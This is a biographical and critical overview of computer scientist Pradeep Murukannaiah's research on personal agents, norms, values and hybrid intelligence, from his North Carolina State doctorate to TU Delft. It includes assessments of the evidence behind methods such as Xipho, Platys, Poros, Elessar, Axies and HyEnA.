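# Pradeep K. Murukannaiah: career and research from North Carolina State University to TU Delft

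## Education, industry work and doctoral research on personal agents, 2005–2016

Pradeep Kumar Murukannaiah is a computer scientist who studies how software agents can learn what people want, value and expect of one another. He is an associate professor in the Interactive Intelligence group at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, according to his home page in July 2026.

According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), Murukannaiah earned an engineering degree in information science from University Visvesvaraya College of Engineering in Bangalore in May 2005. From July 2005 to December 2008 he was a software engineer at the telecommunications company Alcatel-Lucent, where he worked on a system for managing optical networks. He moved data for a neurobiology laboratory at Duke University in the summer of 2009 and was an intern at Google in the summer of 2011, doing machine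 learning for an advertising product. North Carolina State University awarded him a master's degree in December 2011 and a PhD in May 2016. Its computer science department gave him its Outstanding Research Award, which goes to one or two graduate students a year, in April 2016 and its Outstanding Dissertation Award in May 2017.

His adviser was Munindar P. Singh, whose laboratory works on multiagent systems, in which several autonomous programs (agents) act for different people or organisations and interact. Much of the laboratory's work concerns how an agent should behave when its user lives among other people who have claims of their own. In a later dissertation under Singh, *Engineering Multiagent Systems for Ethics Aware and Privacy Respecting Social Computing*, Ajmeri treats privacy as an ethical value and looks for ways to build agents that choose ethically appropriate actions. In his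 course slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2019) presented the first method from Murukannaiah's doctoral work as joint work. The two still publish together, lately on language models.

### A phone that decides when to ring

Most of the doctoral research uses the example of a program that sets a phone to ring aloud, vibrate or stay silent. This program is a personal agent, which acts for one user and adapts to that user's situation and preferences. The phone's owner wants to be reachable but also to work without interruption. A colleague at the next desk wants quiet, and the caller may have an emergency. These people and the programs on their phones form a sociotechnical system. Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with finding out, recording and reconciling what users need from a system.

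Whether a phone's ring is welcome depends on context. In Murukannaiah's doctoral papers, context means any information that bears on the exchange between a user and an application, such as where the user is, what he is doing and who is nearby. (In his later work, he uses the word for the small society that a system serves.) A norm is what one party expects of another, as when people in a meeting expect each other's phones to be silent. A value is a deep motivation for acting in a certain way, such as safety, which may be why a phone's owner lets family calls through during a meeting. The doctorate is mainly about context, and norms and values became central to his research only afterwards, beginning with the norm-aware agents of Ajmeri, Murukannaiah and colleagues in *Arnor* (2017).

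### Designing for context

Murukannaiah's dissertation, *Engineering Personal Agents* (2016), starts from two different problems. A personal agent has to capture what its user means by a situation, such as "in class", and it has to detect that situation from sensor readings, which raises practical questions about devices and batteries. His design method, Xipho, addresses the first problem, and the Platys software addresses the second. He wanted the two to help move computation from central servers to devices that users control.

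*Xipho* (Murukannaiah and Singh, 2014) extended Tropos, an existing method that covers software development from first requirements to code. A designer using Tropos models the actors in a situation, their goals and plans, and how they depend on each other. Hard goals have a clear test of success, while soft goals, such as not disturbing a neighbour, can be met to different degrees. Xipho adds five steps to those of Tropos, which are generic and give no special guidance on context.

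The designer first searches the model for every decision that depends on circumstances. For the phone, these include the choice between silence and vibration, and the conflict between being reachable and working undisturbed. If a decision depends on the owner's situation, the designer adds a belief to the model, but if it depends on someone else's, such as a caller's emergency, the designer adds information that the agent must request from that person.

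In the second step, the designer replaces these placeholders with specific categories. "Ambience" might take the values noisy and quiet. The designer leaves other categories for the user to fill in later, because no developer can know in advance which activities a given owner wants to protect. The third step assigns all sensing to middleware, a shared layer of software between sensors and applications. The fourth turns the model into rules, and the fifth implements them. Under these rules, the phone rings aloud for an emergency call in a noisy room and vibrates in a quiet one. For a casual call, it vibrates in a noisy room and neither rings nor vibrates in a quiet one. The rules also depend on the owner's activity and company and on the neighbour's situation.

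To test Xipho, Murukannaiah and Singh recruited 46 students from a graduate computer science course, who worked alone or in teams of two or three. Some teams used plain Tropos and the others used Xipho, with skills and team sizes balanced between the two groups. Over eight weeks, each team practised on one application and then modelled a second without feedback. The three applications were a smart alarm, a reminder service and a program that encourages exercise. Finally, each student, working alone, judged two models of a third application, one made with Tropos and the other with Xipho.

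In the modelling phase, the Xipho teams spent less time per scenario (p = 0.046, where p is the chance of a gap at least this large if the methods did not really differ) and found the work easier (p = 0.01). Readers found Xipho models easier to understand (p = 0.029), perhaps because the models contained less than half as much text. Completeness did not differ significantly, and neither did average time or effort during the practice phase.

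This is decent evidence for a modest claim. The result on time is only just significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison was also uneven, because Xipho teams received the worked phone example, a context-aware application much like the ones they had to model, while the other teams received example models from Tropos. Some of the advantage may have come from the closer example rather than the five steps. The students also produced only models, not working applications. Murukannaiah and Singh conjectured that applications designed with Xipho would feel more natural to users, but had not yet found a practical way to test this.

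### Learning what a user means by a place

Xipho's third step relies on middleware that can recognise a user's situation in the user's own terms. Murukannaiah and Singh (2015) built such middleware for location, called *Platys*. Phones report position as latitude and longitude, whereas people think of home, the office or the gym. Platys therefore defines a place from the individual user's perspective, as any combination of physical space, activity and social circle. Two classrooms at opposite ends of a campus can be the same place because they are used for the same activity, while a coffee shop can be two places if the user goes there both for a quick coffee and for meetings. An internet chat room can also be a place, even though it has no physical location.

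Only the user can supply these meanings, so the user has to label places, and labelling is tedious. Platys economises through active learning, in which the program picks the examples it asks about:

1. It trains a classifier on the labels it already has.
2. It predicts a place for each recent sensor reading that has no label.
3. It measures how confident each prediction is.
4. It asks the user about the reading with the least confident prediction.

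Suppose a user, Alex, labels his location "home" at 8:30, when his phone detects three WiFi networks. A second label at noon, when the phone detects only one of those networks, gives the program almost no new information. A label at 12:30, when the phone also has a GPS fix, lets the program associate that fix with home. The program can then recognise home at 17:15, when the phone has the same GPS fix but no WiFi.

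For a simple classifier, the dissertation defines the similarity of two GPS readings d kilometres apart as 1/(1 + d), so identical positions score 1 and positions a kilometre apart score 0.5. WiFi, Bluetooth and nearby points of interest have separate measures, and the overall similarity of two readings is their highest score on any measure. The program asks about the reading whose highest similarity to any labelled reading is lowest.

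Platys then uses semi-supervised learning. It copies labels from labelled readings to similar unlabelled ones, discards any that fit no known place well enough, and retrains on the enlarged set.

Ten people, all from a university, carried phones with Platys for three to ten weeks. With active learning, one standard classifier did as well on three labels as it otherwise did on six. That would halve the user's work, but Murukannaiah and Singh had switched active learning off while collecting data. They tested it afterwards by letting the program choose among labels that people had already given, so they could not tell whether users would answer the program's questions when it asked them.

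Platys also beat two methods that use no labels and find places by looking for spots where a person lingers. The data put those methods at a disadvantage, because they need frequent readings and the phones, to save battery, mostly recorded a sensor only when another application had already switched it on. Only six of the ten participants supplied the extra information needed for this comparison.

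In the second test, another 46 students each had four weeks to build the ringing-phone application, half using Platys and half using Android's standard location tools. Thirty-four finished, 18 with Platys and 16 without.

| What Murukannaiah and Singh compared | Result for Platys developers | p |
|---|---|---|
| Total development time | No significant difference | 0.113 |
| Time after preparation | Less | 0.007 |
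| Preparation time | More | 0.001 |
| Time on usability and privacy | Less | 0.021 |
| Complexity of the code | Lower | 0.001 |
| Number of statements in the code | No significant difference | 0.272 |

Murukannaiah and Singh claim in the paper's abstract that developers work faster with Platys, but this is true only when excluding the time they spent learning it. They argue that developers need to learn Platys only once, so the remaining hours approximate how long an experienced developer would take. The argument is reasonable, but 86% of the students were new to mobile or location-based development, and nobody in the study built a second application.

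Fourteen of the 18 Platys applications let the owner protect privacy by setting a sharing rule for each social circle, but none of the other 16 did. Ten of those 16 asked the owner every time before telling a caller where he was, so their replies were not fully automatic. Platys supplies sharing rules ready-made, so the difference between the groups mostly reflects what developers did not have to build. The researchers judged usability themselves, from the applications and the students' descriptions, without involving end users.

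Platys learns on the user's own phone and computer, which the dissertation lists among its main privacy protections. In the prototype, however, the components exchanged labels and sensor data through Dropbox, so the data passed through a company's servers.

### Conflicts that context does not settle

Context can resolve a conflict between one phone owner's own goals, such as being reachable at lunch and undisturbed at work. Conflicts between people are harder to resolve because the parties may believe different things about the world. In *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Argumentation-Based Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (2015), a conference paper that did not become a chapter of the dissertation, Murukannaiah, Kalia and colleagues proposed settling such conflicts by examining the beliefs behind each goal. They borrowed the analysis of competing hypotheses from intelligence work, where an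 analyst checks every piece of evidence against every hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and they used the rival goals as the hypotheses.

In their example, a city can afford extra security either on trains or at hotels. American intelligence suspects an attack on trains, British intelligence suspects one on hotels, and the trains have just received new security equipment. Two of these beliefs count against spending on trains and only one against spending on hotels, so the original technique favours the hotels.

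In the new version, Arg-ACH, the analyst must fit each belief into a standard pattern of argument, such as an appeal to expert opinion or an analogy. Each pattern comes with critical questions, such as whether the expert is credible or whether a similar case turned out differently. By answering these questions, the analyst in the example discovers that the American agency has helped to foil earlier attacks, and that attackers struck the Delhi metro although it had the same equipment. The analyst then gives every argument three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A goal's score is the average of the belief in the arguments for it and the disbelief in the arguments against it. Trains score (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.63, and hotels score (0.2 + 0.1)/2, or 0.15, which reverses the earlier decision.

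The analyst still sets the numbers by judgement, but the method adds a record of the reasons, which a colleague can inspect and dispute.

Twenty students tried the problem, with airports added as a third option. Ten used each technique, and all drew on a database of 34 invented beliefs. Those using Arg-ACH chained more beliefs and stated more of their assumptions. Their rankings also agreed more closely. Seven of the ten put trains first, while the other group split evenly between trains and airports. The Arg-ACH group took significantly longer but did not rate the task as significantly harder. In the abstract, Murukannaiah and colleagues also claimed better coverage of beliefs, but the difference in the number of beliefs used was not significant (p = 0.11), which they attributed to the small database. They also acknowledged that all the students were novices and that the two groups had used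 different software. The study measured whether analysts reached the same answer, not whether that answer was correct.

The last part of the dissertation also concerns arguments, this time between users of a running system. For example, Alice uploads a party photo that shows Bob, who would have preferred that she had not. Muppet, the dissertation's model for such cases, uses the context and each person's preference and reasons to predict the sharing policy that everyone involved is most likely to accept. Murukannaiah generated 2,160 scenarios and asked 988 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose the most suitable policy for the ones they saw. The most restrictive preference in a group influenced their choices more than the majority's preference did. Reasons for sharing generally had more influence than reasons against it, unless the objector cited exceptional circumstances.

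A model that included the arguments predicted these choices more accurately than models without them. The workers were judging invented photos of other people, which is much easier than compromising over their own. Most of the model's errors occurred when arguments and preferences conflicted. Murukannaiah took this to mean that people weigh arguments subjectively, and that a system meant to help them would have to learn from each user.

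## Rochester, 2016–2019: requirements from crowds, privacy, and agents that follow norms

Murukannaiah moved to the Rochester Institute of Technology, in New York State, in the month he received his doctorate. According to his CV, he was a postdoctoral research scientist in its software engineering department from May 2016 to January 2017 and then an assistant professor there until August 2019. He taught courses on secure software and on data science for software engineers. In March 2018 the US National Science Foundation began funding a $360,000 site at Rochester where undergraduates, especially those from universities with few research opportunities, could try research in software engineering. He writes in the CV's summary that he led this site, but he gives his role as senior personnel in the CV's list of grants.

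### Smart-home ideas from strangers

In the studies for Murukannaiah's doctorate, computer science students worked out what a phone's owner and neighbours might want. Crowd requirements engineering instead collects requirements from members of the public, usually online. This is cheap and reaches many kinds of user, but the contributors have no training and cannot build on each other's suggestions as people in a meeting can. In *Acquiring Creative Requirements from the Crowd*, Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and Singh (2016) tested whether showing crowd workers a few earlier ideas could make up for this lack of interaction, and whose ideas should be shown.

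They recruited 600 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, half to propose requirements for a smart home and half to rate them. Each proposer had to write at least ten requirements, stating who wanted the feature, what it should do and why. In one sample, a pet owner wants the home to report when the dog uses its door. The first 50 proposers saw a single example from the researchers. The next 128 each saw ten ideas from the first group, and the last 122 each saw ten from the second group. Proposers earned $3, plus up to $1 for ideas more creative than those they had seen.

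Before starting, each worker filled in two questionnaires. The Mini-IPIP uses 20 statements to measure extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The Creative Personality Scale measures creative potential from how well 30 adjectives describe the worker. "Unconventional" and "snobbish" raise the score, while "conservative" and "honest" lower it. The researchers used these scores to decide whose ideas each later worker saw. Some workers saw ideas from people with similar personalities, some from people with different ones, and some from a mixture. Three other strategies matched workers by creative potential.

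The proposers produced 2,966 usable ideas, which the raters scored from 1 to 5 for novelty and usefulness. Ideas from workers with more creative potential, openness and conscientiousness scored higher for novelty, while those from agreeable and conscientious workers scored higher for usefulness. Extraverts' ideas scored lower for usefulness. Earlier studies had found extraverts more creative, but had tested them in groups or classrooms, and Murukannaiah and colleagues attributed the difference to crowd workers working alone.

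Personality and creative potential together accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in novelty and 2% of the variation in usefulness, so the questionnaires would barely help identify people with good ideas. Murukannaiah and colleagues replied that a weak prediction can still reveal a real trend. That is true, but their analysis treated the ideas as independent, although each person wrote about ten and one person's ideas tend to resemble each other. The p-values therefore probably overstate the evidence.

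The choice of examples seems to have mattered more. Workers who saw ideas from a mixture of similar and dissimilar people averaged 3.51 for novelty in the second stage and 3.42 in the third. The other two personality strategies averaged between 2.98 and 3.22. Across all strategies, novelty rose from 3.05 in the first stage to 3.26 in the third, but the rise was not significant (p = 0.13). It became significant when the researchers kept only the two best strategies. Because they picked those strategies using the same data, some of the improvement may be luck. Usefulness did not differ significantly between strategies or stages.

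Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and Singh (2017) presented the results as a public dataset in *Toward Automating Crowd RE*. It contains the requirements, their ratings, and the demographics, personality scores and creative potential of the people who wrote them. The researchers hoped that others would use it to develop software for analysing what crowds write, since a large crowd produces more text than analysts can read. The project's website, CrowdRE, includes a request that users of the data cite the 2016 paper.

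People also express requirements without being asked, in app reviews and online forums. Murukannaiah's publication list on dblp, a computer science bibliography, includes a 2017 paper on Canary, a tool for extracting requirements from online discussions. It also includes a 2018 paper on classifying app reviews through active learning, which Platys had used to reduce the labelling of places.

### A database of privacy incidents

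Murukannaiah also worked on a database of privacy incidents. He presented PrIncipedia, an encyclopedia of such incidents, with Jessica Staddon and two others in 2016. In 2017 he published a conference paper, *Learning a Privacy Incidents Database*, with Staddon and three others, and that August he gave a keynote in Calgary on using the database to analyse privacy. In May 2019, three months before he left, Rochester gave him $5,000 to develop PrIncipedia as a community platform.

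### Adding norms to the design

His other privacy research was on personal agents. He worked with Singh and two researchers at North Carolina State, Nirav Ajmeri and Hui Guo, and three chapters of Ajmeri's dissertation draw on this research. The team treated a ringing phone as a privacy problem because it intrudes on people nearby, may earn its owner disapproving looks, and can lead to a conversation that others overhear.

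Their first design method, Arnor, extends Xipho by having the designer write down norms. A norm has four parts: the person who owes something, the person to whom it is owed, the condition under which it applies, and what must then happen. For example, during a meeting, a phone's owner owes it to coworkers to keep the phone silent. People sanction others for breaking or keeping a norm, for instance with a scowl or a smile.

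The designer first lists the people involved and their goals, then the contexts in which those goals matter. Next, the designer lists the norms and the conflicts between them. For instance, the duty to answer a friend's call conflicts with the duty to keep quiet in a meeting, so the designer records which duty has priority during a meeting. Finally, the designer considers how the agent should adjust as people react to what it does.

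To test Arnor, Ajmeri and colleagues had 30 graduate students build a ringing-phone agent over six weeks, some with Arnor and others with Xipho. The Arnor group took 13.3 hours on average, compared with 17.7 for the Xipho group, and found the work easier. The two groups' models did not differ significantly in quality.

The researchers then tested the students' agents in simulated meetings. In some, the rule of silence expired, most people left, or the attendees stopped minding the noise. Both groups had implemented 80% of the features needed to adapt to such changes. All of the Arnor group's features worked correctly, compared with 95% of the Xipho group's. Arnor agents received fewer sanctions than Xipho agents in three of the four scenarios, but both followed the norms about equally often. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledged that the students had built only one kind of application and that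 the agents mostly reflected their developers' own attitudes to privacy.

### Explaining a broken norm

People who break a norm often explain why. If Alice takes a call during a meeting and says it was from her sick father, her colleagues may forgive her. They may also learn that the norm has an exception for urgent calls. In *Robust Norm Emergence by Revealing and Reasoning about Context* (2018), Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues built this kind of exchange into agents they called Poros.

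When a call arrives, a Poros agent uses its record of earlier calls to predict whether ringing or staying silent will give the better result for everyone. It then tells the people nearby who is calling and how urgent the call is, and tells the caller where the phone's owner is and with whom. The agents of the caller and the people nearby work out what they would have done in the same situation and approve or disapprove accordingly. Each agent stores the outcome for later decisions, so the agents gradually learn the exceptions to their society's norms.

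The researchers simulated societies of 250 and 1,000 agents that moved between homes, parties, meetings, a library and an emergency room. They compared Poros with agents that followed fixed norms and with agents that learned from sanctions but received no explanations. Agents judged that an action complied with the norms in 82–83% of cases with Poros, 61–64% with sanctions alone and about 52% with fixed norms. The average payoff per call was about 2.2 with Poros, 1.2 with sanctions alone and 0.5 with fixed norms.

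Part of this gain comes from the scoring. If a relative makes an urgent call during a meeting and the phone rings, the caller and the phone's owner score 1 each. Without explanations, a neighbour scores −1, so the total is 1. With Poros, a neighbour who would also have answered scores +1, so the total is 3. The simulation therefore assumes that a good explanation makes an interruption as welcome as silence, although real colleagues might forgive the interruption and still be distracted by it.

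When agents gave more weight to their neighbours' interests than to their own, they ignored calls they should have answered, and the average payoff fell below zero. Selfish agents did almost as well as even-handed ones, because answering a call usually helped the caller too.

Poros agents always disclose the context, so Alice's phone would tell the whole meeting about her father's illness. Ajmeri and colleagues recognised this as a threat to privacy and left the question of what an agent should reveal to future work. They also suggested studying white lies, such as saying that someone's son is in hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation.

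### Weighing everyone's values

People may want different things even when norms are clear and explanations are honest. In *Elessar*, Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) proposed choosing the action that best serves the values of everyone affected. They treated obeying norms as only a weak standard of ethics and based a stronger one on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. The paper came out after Murukannaiah had moved to Delft, at the same conference as *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020), which set out a broader research programme.

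In their example, a student named Frank is visiting Times Square with his uncle Harold. An app on Frank's phone can share their location with everyone, with common friends, or only with Frank's mother, Grace, whom he has promised to keep informed. Frank cares most about pleasure and recognition, while Harold values privacy most and has forbidden Frank to share his location publicly.

Each person gives each value a weight, and the agent estimates how well each option serves each value. For each value, it then calculates every option's shortfall, which is zero for the option that serves the value best and equals the full weight for the option that serves it worst. S is the total of an option's shortfalls, and R is the largest single shortfall. The table below uses illustrative numbers from the paper and leaves out four values that every option serves equally well.

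| Share with | Frank's pleasure (weight 2) | Frank's recognition (weight 2) | Frank's security (weight 1) | Harold's privacy (weight 4) | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Only Grace | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

To combine the two measures, the agent rescales each so that the best option scores 0 and the worst scores 1. It then calculates

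Q = k × (rescaled S) + (1 − k) × (rescaled R)

and prefers the option with the lowest Q. The constant k sets the importance of the total relative to the largest shortfall, and here it is 0.5. For sharing only with Grace, Q = 0.5 × (5 − 4.5)/(6 − 4.5) + 0.5 × (2 − 2)/(4 − 2), or about 0.17. The app therefore tells only Grace, which keeps Frank's promise and respects Harold's wishes.

The outcome depends heavily on k. Sharing with everyone has the smallest total shortfall and would win if k were above 0.75. The method also departs from Rawls in one respect, because R is the largest loss on a single value, not the largest total loss to one person. When the app tells only Grace, Frank's three losses add up to 5, which is more than Harold loses under any option. A rule that minimised the largest total loss to any one person would have rejected the option Elessar chose.

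To test the method on a larger scale, the researchers surveyed 58 university students, 81% of them men. The students described their attitudes to privacy and chose who to share their location with in settings such as a graduation, a hurricane and a bar they had entered with a fake ID. The researchers then simulated 580 agents, each with the preferences of one of the students, and compared four ways of deciding.

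| Rule for choosing | Average experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Phone owner's values only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive policy | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority preference | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

The fairness score rises as the gap between the best-off and worst-off users narrows. Elessar mainly helped the worst-off, whose losses were about half as large as under the next best rule. Its average was only 2% higher than majority preference's. In a society where most people were relaxed about privacy, majority preference had a slightly better average, but Elessar still did best for the worst-off.

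Ajmeri and colleagues defended using simulation because they had based the agents on real people's answers to vivid scenarios and tried several mixtures of attitudes. This makes the agents' preferences more realistic, but it gives little evidence of how people would react to the agents' choices. The researchers set the satisfaction scores themselves, assuming that people are happiest with their preferred policy and less happy the further the app departs from it. Elessar agents also knew everyone's values, whereas a real phone would have to infer them. The differences were highly significant (p < 0.01), but the tests drew on thousands of simulated steps rather than a large sample of people. The experiment shows that the rule protects the worst-off when the agent has accurate values and satisfaction scores, but not that users would find its decisions fair.

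Real users might also misstate their values. If Frank raised the weight on his pleasure from 2 to 4, the largest shortfall would be 4 whatever the app did. The app would then choose by the total and share Harold's location with everyone. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledged that unethical agents could exploit ethical ones, and suggested sanctions and an artificial counterpart to guilt as safeguards.

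## Joining TU Delft and the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, and learning values from text, 2019–2025

Murukannaiah moved to TU Delft's Interactive Intelligence group in August 2019 as an assistant professor, a rank he still held in October 2024. Catholijn Jonker, who works in the group and at Leiden University, became a regular co-author. In 2020 he became the daily supervisor of two doctoral students, Enrico Liscio at Delft and Michiel van der Meer at Leiden. Liscio received his doctorate with distinction in April 2024 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. In *Personal Vision* (2024), Murukannaiah writes that he started developing his research on language and hybrid intelligence only after coming to Delft.

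### The Hybrid Intelligence Centre

Hybrid intelligence combines human and artificial intelligence so that AI supports people rather than replacing them. The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch consortium of more than 100 researchers who work on this idea. The Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science funds it through the Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research, with a grant that runs from January 2020 to December 2029.

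Murukannaiah became an affiliated member of the centre because its aims overlapped with his own. He had no part in the grant proposal. From 2020 to 2022 he was one of two coordinators of explainable AI, one of the centre's four research lines. The others were collaborative, adaptive and responsible AI. In 2023 he became coordinator of the centre's four use cases, which are robotic surgery, diabetes management, assistance for scientists, and education. He helps the leaders of each use case develop their plans and connects them with each other and with outsiders. That year he also became co-chair of the centre's three-member diversity committee, which writes guidelines for inclusive recruitment. According to his CV, he also represented the consortium when its grant came up for mid-term renewal. The centre has funded three of his doctoral students: van der Meer, and two at Groningen and Utrecht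 whom he co-supervises.

### Ethics beyond the single machine

*New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, published in May 2020, set out the research programme that Murukannaiah brought to Delft. It won the prize for the best visionary ("Blue Sky") paper at the main conference on multiagent systems. Murukannaiah and colleagues criticised most research on AI ethics for considering one machine at a time and largely leaving out the society around it. Some researchers ask what a self-driving car should do in a version of the trolley problem, where every available choice harms someone, while others ask whether a learning algorithm makes biased decisions.

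Murukannaiah and colleagues started from people and organisations, which they called principals, and treated software agents as their helpers. In their view, ethical problems arise when principals deal with one another, as when a phone rings in a meeting. The programme therefore aims to design sociotechnical systems that reflect the values of the people in them, and to build agents that can function well in such systems.

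The argument predates Murukannaiah's move to Delft. In *Engineering Ethical Multiagent Systems*, a set of slides from May 2019 that Murukannaiah helped with, Singh objected that current approaches focus on single agents. Singh listed the trolley problem with other dilemmas, including speeding to a hospital and the plot of *Les Misérables*, and named minimising dilemmas as one element of an ethical system. That is probably the best reason for studying whole systems, since a society that fed the poor would spare a man from having to choose between stealing bread and letting his family starve.

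In *Personal Vision*, Murukannaiah describes principals who act autonomously on their values and are accountable to one another under the system's norms. He treats norms and values as checks on each other, so designers should test the norms against the members' values and the members' conduct against the norms. He presented no experiment with this programme, and it leaves open what to do about outsiders, whom a system can treat badly even when it reflects its members' values. The programme also depends on knowing those values, which the Elessar simulations assumed were known. Murukannaiah and his students use the term value inference for finding out which values matter in a context and how much weight each person gives them.

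### Drawing a list of values from citizens' comments

Their main evidence came from participatory value evaluation, a kind of consultation in which citizens choose among policy options within limits and explain their choices. Two consultations took place in the Netherlands in spring 2020. In one, 1,376 people advised the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân on its future energy policy. In the other, tens of thousands of people nationwide advised on which Covid-19 restrictions to lift first. After cleaning the data, the researchers had 3,221 comments on energy and 59,461 on Covid-19.

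*Axies* (Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method for turning such comments into a list of values, in which a program selects the comments and people judge which values lie behind them. The program converts every comment into 768 numbers, so that comments with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then shows the annotator the comment that differs most from everything the group has read and from the values the annotator has already noted. The annotator names any value behind the comment, adds keywords, and stops when new comments no longer change the list.

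Each annotator first lists values alone. The group then meets to combine the lists, starting with the two most similar values, which the annotators can merge, reword or leave unchanged. Finally, they write down what a person who holds each value wants. One group's Covid-19 list included "mental health", with the keywords loneliness, quality of life and stress, and the goal of protecting one's emotional and psychological well-being.

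Six researchers tried Axies in two groups of three. For each topic, they spent a little over an hour reading alone and about two hours merging their lists. One group ended with 11 values for Covid-19 and 14 for energy, the other with 9 and 13. Two graduate students trained in technology and policy then rated how useful each value would be to a policymaker, without knowing which list it came from. They rated the values from each topic much higher for policy on that topic than for policy on the other. This test is easy to pass because a name such as "energy independence" reveals its topic. Fifty-two crowd workers also found the values clear, with average ratings of 4.41 out of 5 for Covid-19 and 4.11 for energy.

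The list may reflect the analysts as much as the citizens. Liscio and colleagues tested this by comparing the two groups' lists. Crowd workers labelled the same 100 comments per topic with each list, and every value in one list shared comments with a value in the other. Liscio and colleagues concluded that the lists were consistent, but a single shared comment was enough to count as a match. The value names suggest larger differences. For Covid-19, one group listed "nuclear family" and "feasibility", while the other listed "conformity" and "acceptance of misbehaviour". Only one group's energy list included "free market economy". A separate team of four annotators had arrived at 18 values for the same energy consultation.

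Axies limits what analysts can invent, since they have to find each value in real comments and defend it to colleagues, but it has less control over what they notice and how they group it. All six were highly educated researchers between 20 and 35 who already worked on values, so they could have shared a bias even if the groups had agreed. More varied annotators would be a better safeguard. Researchers can also study the disagreement itself. For *Taking a SEAT* (2025), five annotators labelled 50 of the energy comments for sentiment, emotion, argument, topic and values, so that researchers could try to predict how different people interpret the values in a comment.

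In 2022 the Delft team published a comparison of the Axies lists with the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's general list of ten basic values, which include security, benevolence and self-direction. The team wanted specific lists because priorities change with context. For example, someone who usually puts freedom before safety may reverse the order in a pandemic. The policy-trained raters found the Axies values more useful than Schwartz's on the topics those lists covered. The crowd workers, who now numbered 72, also found Axies values in comments more often than Schwartz's and agreed more about where they applied, although agreement was low with every list. Schwartz's values were clearer than the Axies values for energy and about as clear as those for Covid-19.

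None of these tests shows how much the program helps. Liscio et al. left a comparison of Axies with fully manual work to future research in their prize-winning 2022 poster, *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*.

### Extracting arguments with a crowd

Six experts had summarised the arguments in the Covid-19 consultation by hand. They had a month for the whole project, including the design of the consultation, and read the comments of only 2,237 of the 26,293 participants who had commented on three of the proposals. The three proposals were to let young people meet in small groups, to lift all restrictions for people who were immune, and to reopen restaurants and entertainment. HyEnA, a method for extracting arguments from opinions, aims to produce such a summary from fewer comments. The first version won the best paper award at a conference on hybrid intelligence in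 2022. In *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining*, van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues (2024) added a final step that uses a language model.

HyEnA works in three phases:

1. Five crowd workers per proposal each read 51 comments. As in Axies, the program looks for comments unlike those already read, but it also picks the clearest of the five most distant. The workers write down each new argument in their own words. From a parent's remark that a daughter missed her friends, one worker extracted the argument that meeting would be good for children's psychological health.
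2. Other workers look at pairs of arguments and judge whether they make the same point. The program scores each pair on similarity of meaning and of topic. If the workers call a pair similar, it assumes the same of pairs that score at least as high on both measures, and if they call a pair different, it assumes the same of pairs that score no higher on either. This saved about 60% of the comparisons. The program then groups similar arguments.
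3. ChatGPT writes one short argument to represent each group.

Van der Meer and colleagues compared HyEnA with ArgKP, an automatic system that picks out representative comments and matches the rest to them. Of the comments that the HyEnA workers had read, HyEnA linked 34% to an argument and ArgKP linked 16%. Crowd workers judged 80% of HyEnA's links and 56% of ArgKP's correct. In a separate check, the ChatGPT step did not improve precision, which was 0.79 without it and 0.77 with it.

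The gap in coverage is partly due to how the researchers chose the comments. HyEnA's program had selected unusual ones, while ArgKP is better suited to popular arguments. When the researchers scored each method on all the comments it had processed, HyEnA was only slightly ahead on two proposals, and ArgKP was ahead on the proposal about immune people, where many participants repeated the same objections. HyEnA is therefore more useful for finding minority arguments than for measuring how common an argument is. The difference in precision is better evidence for HyEnA, although the judges often disagreed. Van der Meer and colleagues acknowledged that newer language models would probably do better than ArgKP but did not test one on the whole task.

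The comparison with the experts is more impressive. Across the three proposals, the HyEnA lists included 25 of the experts' 30 arguments and 10 that the experts did not have, including one about young people's physical well-being. One of the five they missed was that reopening restaurants could help build herd immunity. The HyEnA workers read 765 comments, and van der Meer and colleagues estimated that the experts had read about 3,000.

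They concluded that HyEnA takes less human effort, but they measured effort by the number of comments read. In the second phase alone, 243 crowd workers judged 3,302 pairs of arguments, with three people judging each pair. Crowd workers are easier to find at short notice than policy experts, so HyEnA may still be faster or cheaper, but the study did not compare hours or costs.

### When choices and reasons disagree

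A list of values or arguments describes a whole population. To find out what matters most to one citizen, a researcher can look at the citizen's choices or stated reasons, but the two may conflict. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) compared ways of combining them. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert of TU Delft was first author of an earlier version in 2022.

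The researchers used the energy consultation, in which each resident divided 100 points among six options and could explain each choice. Annotators had already marked the values in these explanations, and the researchers kept the five most frequent. They counted a value as relevant to an option if it appeared in at least 20 explanations of that option. A resident's score for a value is the total number of points they gave to the options it was relevant to.

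One of their examples is a citizen who gives 30 points to leadership by the municipality, 40 to action by residents, 10 to the market and 20 to large energy sites in a few places. If she explained only the 40 points, by saying that residents should be able to make their own decisions, annotators would label her comment "self-determination", which ranks last when her values are estimated from her choices alone.

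| Value | Municipality | Residents | Market | Large sites | Score from choices | Score after comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 30 | 40 → 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Nature and landscape | 30 | 40 → 0 | not relevant | 20 | 90 | 50 |
| Leadership | 30 | 40 → 0 | 10 | not relevant | 80 | 40 |
| Cooperation | 30 | 40 → 0 | 10 | not relevant | 80 | 40 |
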